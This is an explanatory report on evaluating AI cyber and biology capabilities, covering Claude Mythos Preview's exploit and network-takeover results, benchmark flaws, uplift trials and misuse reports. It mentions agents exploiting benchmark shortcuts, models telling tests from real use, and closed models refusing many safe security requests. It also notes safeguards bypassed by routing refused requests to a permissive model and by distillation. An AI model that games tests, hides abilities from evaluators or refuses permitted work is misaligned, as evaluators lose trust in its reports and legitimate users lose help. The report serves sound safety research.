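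The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

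The size of the improvement varies greatly from one test to another:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, probably in 250 attempts | Carlini and colleagues |
| Programs fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | 0 | 10 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Known flaws reproduced from a short description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
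| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 16 | 22 | AISI |

The first two tests give credit mainly for a complete result, and they show very large jumps. The third and fourth show solid but unremarkable gains. In the third, the model only has to trigger a flaw that someone has described to it, and the fourth gives credit for partial progress.

A moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long task. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the whole exploit in 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will succeed in 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. Real attacks are messier, since steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry, but the general point still holds. On a task with many steps, a model can become much more reliable at each one while its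 overall score stays near zero, and then the score rises very quickly.

### How far ahead was it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judges Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits, partly because models already scored too close to the maximum on the older tests for the difference to show.

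Some of the confusion at the time arose because there were two versions of the model. Several testers had used an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development), which was roughly level with GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was considerably stronger. AISI also found a gap between checkpoints. Its follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer checkpoint completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed the industrial site, which the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

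AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. The two models did so well on AISI's longest tasks that its estimates for them have very large upper error bars.

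The evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws is much weaker. After the release, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and that an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

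The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its developers had searched the code with several AI tools before someone scanned it with Mythos Preview. The scan reported five security flaws, and the developers accepted one, which was of low severity. The lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found.

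That may be true of this one scan, but curl still had flaws to find. A later release fixed 18 of them, four of medium severity and 14 of low, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). People found them in a community effort after the Mythos scan, and a rival company's AI system contributed several. The scan therefore missed flaws that others could find, which counts against the idea that the model was far better than anyone else at finding them. It is weaker evidence about the limits of the model's ability, because nobody has shown that this single scan drew on all of it.

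Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. On the second point, Anthropic reports that professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Skill at writing exploits probably contributes to both advantages, because a model that can exploit a flaw has proved that the flaw is real. The clear jump was in writing exploits, where the model's predecessor scored close to zero.

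### Did the skill come from coding or from practice at attacking?

Anthropic says it trained the model to be better at programming and working independently, and that these abilities transferred to attacking software. Some observers suspect instead that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyber tasks. This is conjecture by people without inside knowledge of the training, but it is plausible. Attacking software suits reinforcement learning very well because there is an almost unlimited supply of free software to practise on, and a program can check whether an attack has worked. A company that already trains models to write code has most of the necessary equipment. Sudden leaps in a single skill have also tended to follow training aimed at that skill.

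Only Anthropic knows what it trained on, so its denial that it taught the skill on purpose is the strongest piece of evidence. But Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since a skill that emerges without being taught is more impressive and less embarrassing than one taught deliberately. Outsiders cannot check the denial. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as material from the public web, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and does not mention cyber tasks.

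The model's wider results are some evidence for transfer, because they show a general improvement from which the cyber skill could have come. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, its models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where one divides the two periods. Anthropic credits the improvement to advances by its human researchers, which it has not described publicly. The evidence is weakened because few of the tests in the index were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, and because most of them are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from programming and security tests.

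The pace of progress on software tasks is also consistent with transfer. AISI compared its cyber results with those of METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can complete. METR's results imply that this length doubles every 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two skills should improve at similar rates if one contributes to the other, but they would also do so if companies were training models for both.

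General intelligence explains the skill less well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got every problem right in a well-known mathematics competition but scored 0% on a benchmark of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, so the comparison is rough, but excellence at mathematics was clearly not enough. If the skill came by transfer, it probably came from long programming tasks with tools, which were already Anthropic's speciality.

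Steady general progress could have produced the leap in exploit scores, which seems to be the best evidence for direct training, because small improvements at each step compound over a long task. The gain on tests with partial credit was much smaller. Transfer is the more likely explanation on present evidence, though the word "explicitly" could still allow for a good deal of relevant training. Ordinary programming work includes finding memory errors, repairing security flaws and writing tests that make a program crash, so a model could get plenty of practice at parts of an attack from tasks that nobody had labelled as cyber training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model on programming, remove everything related to security from one copy's tasks, and compare the exploits they write. This is possible with open models, but only a developer could do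 it with a model of this size.

### Predicting the next jump

If dangerous skills come mainly from transfer, general progress can give an assessor some warning. When a new model is much better at programming, the assessor should test related skills such as attacking software, even if they weren't part of the training plan, because leaving attack tasks out of training would not prevent a jump in that skill.

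If direct training is the main cause, the list of training tasks would contain the warning signs. The next jump in capability would come in a skill that a program can score automatically and that some company wants to sell. Many kinds of digital work fit that description, but laboratory work mostly does not, because checking a result there takes time and materials. Such a jump would also spread faster, because other developers could build similar training tasks and might get similar results from smaller models, including open ones.

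Under either explanation, the score on the dangerous task itself is a poor basis for predicting when a jump will happen. Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at writing exploits in an assessment that Anthropic published only a month before it announced Mythos Preview. A score near zero can mean that a model is far from succeeding or that it fails only at the last few of many steps. Tests that record partial progress can distinguish these cases. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's network simulation, which was a better warning than its two Firefox exploits.

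The next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, did not repeat the leap. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On Irregular's attack scenarios it scored 36.7%, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of that size fits either explanation, since general progress may have slowed or the easiest gains from cyber practice may have been used up. Assessors therefore can't reliably predict the size of the next jump from the last one. It is safer to measure each new checkpoint, including later versions of a model that has already been tested.

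## Why do test results often fail to hold outside the test?

Claude Opus 4.6's near-zero score at writing exploits was a poor guide to what Anthropic's next model could do. Scores can also overstate how useful a model is to a wrongdoer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had listed much the same problem in its 2025 draft. The gap has several causes, which distort scores in different ways.

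### Tests that leave out the hard part

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test has low construct validity if it leaves out what makes the real task difficult. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. Network attack simulations in which nobody defends the network have a similar weakness.

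Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but experts disagree about nearly half of those concepts, such as "harmlessness".

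The first figure is probably generous, because the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their own design was more realistic. It is also imprecise, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit covered only conference papers, so it provides little evidence about the tests that AI companies build for themselves, including those for dangerous abilities.

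### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering them. This likely happened with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, since Bean and colleagues point out that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores a great deal. This can happen without anyone cheating, because benchmark questions spread around the web, and many developers trying to improve on the same test end up favouring techniques that suit it.

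An agent may also reach the answer without doing the work. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the result from an existing file. They also found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answer keys, which can make a good agent look worse than it is. The original benchmark has only 45 tasks. These faults were hard to spot earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

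Scores remained high after the researchers fixed these problems. The best agent got 100% on the corrected benchmark, and the twelve agents tested scored between 84% and 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The agents did have the skill, even though the original scores had been poor evidence for it. An assessor who discovers that a test is contaminated or easy to game should therefore discard the result, and not conclude that the model lacks the ability.

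### Scores near the maximum

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation (top models scoring too close together to rank) in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the error expected from chance:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and close to 0 if the gap between the first and fifth is much bigger than chance would produce. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 7.8 points, so the index is e^(−(3/7.8)²) ≈ 0.86. They describe an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

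That number depends heavily on one choice in the formula, which uses the square root of the number of questions, instead of the usual number itself, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. With the usual formula, the standard error in the example is only about 1.7 points, and the index falls to about 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

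In a study of 60 benchmarks, those with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, since only four of the benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Saturation can be good news, because models may have mastered the task. But a score of 97% looks like mastery of a whole field when it may only mean that the test has no harder questions. Saturation can also hide progress, because a developer who compares a new model with an older, safe one on a saturated test will find them equally capable even if the new one is far ahead.

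### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model is right every time. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with one question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

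The researchers used the six answers to each question to calculate the chance that four picked at random would all be right. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has only a one in three chance, because 10 of the 15 ways to pick four answers include the wrong one. To pass a group of four questions, a model needs four right answers to each, or 16 in all.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
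|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, that average would be about 61% (0.97¹⁶). It is higher because the mistakes cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

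These figures overstate how unreliable models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. On text-only questions, the top nine models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. People were right 90.8% of the time on the questions they tried, which is worse than the best models. Nobody tested whether people are consistent, so we can't conclude from the exam that models are less reliable than humans.

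Inconsistency matters less for misuse when the user can recognise a failure. Someone attacking a private copy of a program can discard exploits that don't work and needs only one of 16 attempts to succeed, which nearly every model managed in nearly every group. A novice who spends weeks following a model's instructions in a laboratory may never find out which answer was wrong. The same single-try score can therefore understate how much a model helps the attacker and overstate how much it helps the novice.

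### Help with only some of the steps

Suppose a harmful project has four steps. A novice working alone has a 50% chance of success at each of the first three and a 5% chance at the last. A model raises the chance at each of the first three to 90% but leaves the last at 5%. The model would look very capable on a test of the first three steps, but the novice's chance of finishing the project rises only from 0.5³ × 0.05 ≈ 0.6% to 0.9³ × 0.05 ≈ 3.6%.

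More than 96% of these novices would still fail, so the 90% score greatly overstates what the model does for any one of them. But nearly six times as many would succeed. If a single success could kill many people, that increase matters more than the high failure rate.

Benchmarks test the model alone, so they can't measure how much it helps the person using it. Uplift trials measure this by comparing people with and without a model. Two such trials in biology came out in February 2026 with very different results.

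### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long computer task, either with or without models. The study used eight sets of questions and tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

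Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is still a large uplift, at roughly three and a half times. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

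Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, everyone received the published paper that explained the central method, and the group without models did about as well (58%, against 53% with models). Models seem to have helped less once people had a good source.

The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a few found the exact questions from two public tests online. The researchers stopped using one of those tests early. They also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, which is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty.

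### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five practical tasks that stand in for a dual-use project. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The industry's Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders and had input into the design but no authority over it.

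Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished a core sequence of three tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so finding no significant difference falls well short of showing that models made no difference.

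Other results favour the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest gain, which narrowly missed statistical significance, was on a task that 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but a modest benefit is the most likely reading.

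### Why the two trials disagree

Some of the disagreement could be chance, but the intervals don't overlap, since the one for the computer study starts at 2.63 and the one for the laboratory's main outcome ends at 2.62. The comparison is rough because the trials measured different things in different people, but it suggests that the models really did help more at the computer. Refusals probably don't explain the difference, because the laboratory group used models with their safety classifiers switched off.

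A written test leaves out steps that a novice would have to do in the laboratory. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right technical terms and made sure that it has an answer. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable instructions for one task but often recommended the wrong materials for another, and people with access to models were no better at requesting the right materials than people without it.

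Practical skill is also hard to pass on in writing. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

Novices may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, with 49% against 25% on one test. A more skilled user might have got much more from the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

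Both trials used models from mid-2025, so they are already old by the field's standards. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of how well agents do scientific work, warns that little can be inferred about a newer model from an older one's score. The laboratory result is good evidence that benchmark scores in 2025 overstated how much models helped novices in practice, but poor evidence that today's models would help them just as little.

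Test scores do sometimes carry over to real work. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial in which people reproduced the results of 20 published papers, with or without an agent. The agent roughly halved the time they needed. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit, while every attempt with an agent finished. The work was almost the same as the benchmark task and was done entirely on a computer. If that is why the scores carried over, cyber tests should predict real-world help better than written biology tests do.

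### Why a safety margin does not fix the score

An assessor who distrusts a test score could add a margin, for example by treating 50% as alarming if 60% would be. This works when the error is always in the same direction and about the same size, as with a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light.

Leaked answers and shortcuts raise test scores, while wrong answer keys and weak attempts to draw out a model's best performance lower them. The model itself can also lower its score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the format of the questions moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The direction of the gap differed between safety and capability, and results in one format didn't predict its size.

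Adding a ten-point margin to Opus 4.6's exploit score would not have helped, because the score was close to zero. Adding it to the results of a written biology test in 2025, which already overstated the danger, would have exaggerated the danger further. A margin wide enough to catch the Opus 4.6 case would flag almost every model, including harmless ones.

Test scores also don't translate into harm in the world at any fixed rate. A model that scores ten points higher on a biology exam might help many more novices finish a laboratory project, or no more than before. To find out, researchers have to watch people attempt the project, and even then the result holds only for those people, that project and the models they used.

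## Can a developer list the misuses of a model in advance?

A developer can list most kinds of harm in advance, but it is much harder to foresee how people will cause them, who those people will be and how much harm they will manage to do. Uplift trials do not solve this problem, because researchers can only test misuses they have already thought of. But AI companies now publish accounts of how people have misused their models, which give some idea of which parts of a developer's list tend to be wrong.

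"Unanticipated misuse" can mean three things. A new harm is one that nobody had listed. A new route is an unexpected way of causing a listed harm. New reach means that people cause a familiar harm by a familiar route, but assessors did not expect those people to be able to do it, or did not expect it on that scale.

Suppose an assessor's list has one entry, a skilled gang breaking into a bank's computers and stealing money. A model could give the gang a new route to the money by holding thousands of convincing phone conversations with bank staff. It could give attackers new reach by letting one teenager break into fifty banks in a weekend. It could also enable a new harm if someone used it to overwhelm the banking regulator with thousands of plausible but false complaints, since the list doesn't mention regulators.

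Each kind of surprise defeats a different part of the assessment. If the harm is new, nobody has a test for it. If the route is new, any existing test measures the wrong skill. If the reach is new, the test may measure the right skill, but the assumptions about who would use that skill and how often are wrong.

### Why the list stays incomplete

A threat profile combines an actor, a harm and a chain of tasks, so the number of possible profiles grows by multiplication. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that a model would help lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states in different ways. A lone actor gains information but still lacks practical skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, and an insider can get around checks that would stop an outsider. A state gains less relative to what it already has, though even a small gain may matter more when a state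 has it.

There are 1,140 ways to connect a model to three of 20 common software tools. With those four types of actor and seven kinds of harm, that makes 4 × 7 × 1,140 = 31,920 combinations. Most would be pointless or nearly identical, so assessors can group them. But to group them well, they have to know beforehand which differences will matter.

Misuses are also hard to list in advance because many harmful projects consist of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company shut down, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The aim was to get goods with military uses to Russian customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.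 A capability test would not have helped much either, since any recent model can write a business letter.

Other cases in the report have the same structure. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria as informants on Uyghur fighters. Much of Claude's contribution was translation, which a tester would normally count as a useful skill. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the business behind the profiles.

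### When the useful skill is the harmful one

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2022 case involving a drug-discovery model that proposed new molecules while avoiding toxic ones. Researchers reversed its objective so that it sought toxicity instead. Within hours, it had proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents and others new. Someone would still have had to make and test them.

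Chemical weapons were already a known threat, but the model offered a new route to them. It had to estimate toxicity in order to avoid it, so the harmful ability was part of the useful one. A test of how well it designed safe medicines would have given a reassuring result, and a tester who considered only its intended use would have had no reason to check whether it could design toxic molecules.

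With general-purpose models, developers try to separate the two uses request by request. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in cybersecurity. They collected 430 tasks based on software flaws and made three requests about each, asking for an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and a working exploit. They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts rated each one from 1 (shows only that an attacker could reach the flaw) to 4 (does the damage or very nearly does it). Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as safe.

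The ratings seem to measure something real. When the researchers gave an open model from DeepSeek a proof of concept rated 4, it produced a working exploit on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one. With proofs of concept rated 3, it rose only from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks. But two experts gave the same request the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and more than one time in six they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky.

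Seven of the ten models that Saebo and colleagues tested were closed, with private weights. Five of those refused every exploit and every proof of concept, including the 157 low-risk ones. In all, they turned down between 28% and 62% of safe requests. The researchers summarise performance in one number:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A blanket rule that ignores the details of a request, allowing explanations and blocking everything else, would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a score of 0.733. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored lower, at 0.724.

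The two closed models that answered some of the requests for proofs of concept were poor at distinguishing low-risk requests from high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk requests and 13% of the high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk requests (93%) than the high-risk ones (76%). The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

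These figures depend on labels that some security professionals would dispute. A tester hired to break into a company's systems may have a good reason to ask for an exploit, and an attacker also starts by understanding the flaw. The labels reflect what the user asks for but not why, which a model usually can't verify anyway. When Saebo and colleagues added a sentence or two explaining the user's purpose, three of the five models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted fewer of the safe ones.

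Even a developer who has correctly listed "attacks on software" as a misuse can't turn that entry into a list of requests to block without also blocking a good deal of defensive work.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training another model on Claude's answers, in this case without permission.

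The seventh area may be the best example of a new route to misuse. Anthropic says its research shows that a model trained on copied exchanges with Claude can help with dangerous biological or cyber work, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, someone could build a dangerous model by asking Claude thousands of harmless questions, and that model would lack Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the evidence that training on one subject can improve performance on another.

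Conventional weapons are harder to classify. The report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in place of human software engineers. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon. The harm was familiar under Anthropic's usage policy, which already banned weapons development, but new under President Biden's executive order, whose examples did not include conventional weapons.

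A developer can forbid a misuse without testing for it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which came out alongside the misuse report, calls cybersecurity and biology among the best-studied areas of misuse and presents new tests for two others, locating people and writing software for weapons. Anthropic also added filters for weapons requests after it found that people were making such requests. It learned what to test for from the misuse, but it should have tested first.

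The new tests suggest that earlier ones would have been a poor substitute. Claude Mythos Preview was best at working out where a photograph was taken, with a median error of 37 km against 181 km for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 did better on software for guiding a simulated drone to a parked vehicle. Its drone hit the vehicle in 80% of launches, against 70% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the weapons tests only in simulation and did not measure how much the models would help a real group, so the results are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how dangerous any of them is.

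### One person doing the work of a team

New reach seems to be the most common surprise in the report. In Mali, someone who was probably an independent consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering all three national mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards. An assessor could easily have foreseen that a government would spy on its own citizens, but might not have expected that one person with a subscription could do most of the engineering.

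Even the new tests don't cover this case, because they measure how well a model can find people, whereas the consultant needed help designing and writing a large software system. Ordinary coding benchmarks come closer to measuring that skill, but assessors don't normally read them as tests of surveillance. It is also unclear how much difference Claude made, because a state can hire more programmers or buy a commercial system.

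The same question applies to the cyber cases. One French-speaking activist, working with stolen access keys, got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its experienced investigators made that judgement without a comparison group, but Townsend (2026) reports a similar concern from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

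Anthropic argues that models are dangerous less because they write exploits than because they help throughout an attack, letting people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. This is a useful corrective to tests that focus on exploits, but it may not stay true for long. None of the cyber cases involved Mythos-class models, and Mythos Preview is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Even with weaker models, one group of Chinese-speaking operators found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

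### The study of 832 banned accounts

In a more systematic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared what the users did with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted an existing category.

This is weaker evidence that misuse is predictable than it sounds, partly because of how the researchers chose the accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the researchers picked only those with enough detail to match against the catalogue. Some categories are also very broad. The most common, "Develop Capabilities", was used by 69% of the accounts and would cover many things that nobody had specifically foreseen.

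The study also found that the catalogue has an entry for each stage of an attack but none for a model that joins the stages together. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it suspected of having state backing. The group used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, yet it received a risk score of 100, the highest possible. Unlike those accounts, it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide for itself what to do next.

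An assessor who only counted techniques would have missed this. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The comparison is slightly circular, because Anthropic designed the score and made the model's contribution one of its components, so a campaign in which the model did most of the work was bound to score highly.

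Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. But users were also asking for more help inside networks they had already broken into, which suggests that at least part of the increase is real.

Google describes a similar trend. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's September 2026 report includes a case in which attackers who had taken over part of an organisation's cloud system planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems in which several agents work on their own. Some of this software is dual-use. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns about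 intruders who use agent systems made for penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's network to find its weaknesses.

These are cases of new reach, and assessors had partly prepared for them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines covered automation, and AISI's network simulation tested for long attacks. An assessor could have foreseen this kind of attack but would have had trouble predicting how soon it would become common or who would run it.

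### Is misuse mostly predictable after all?

There is a good case that a developer can list a model's misuses in advance. Almost everything in these reports is a version of something people did before AI, such as spying, fraud, propaganda or hacking. Anthropic says none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the attackers relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing. It also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. If even those include few new harms, the ordinary cases are presumably even more predictable.

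The main weakness of this argument is that companies know only about the misuse they detect on their own services, and they mostly look for what is already on their lists. They are least likely to notice new harms, so the published record would look much the same whether new harms were rare or went undetected.

In two of Anthropic's biological cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on new toxins and related molecules, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic's biological filter mostly didn't block them. It was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so it didn't cover new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm. It banned them because they used Claude from countries where it isn't available.

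People can also use models that a company cannot monitor. The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. In another case, a platform serving virologists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could discover this only because the developers had used Claude to build the platform.

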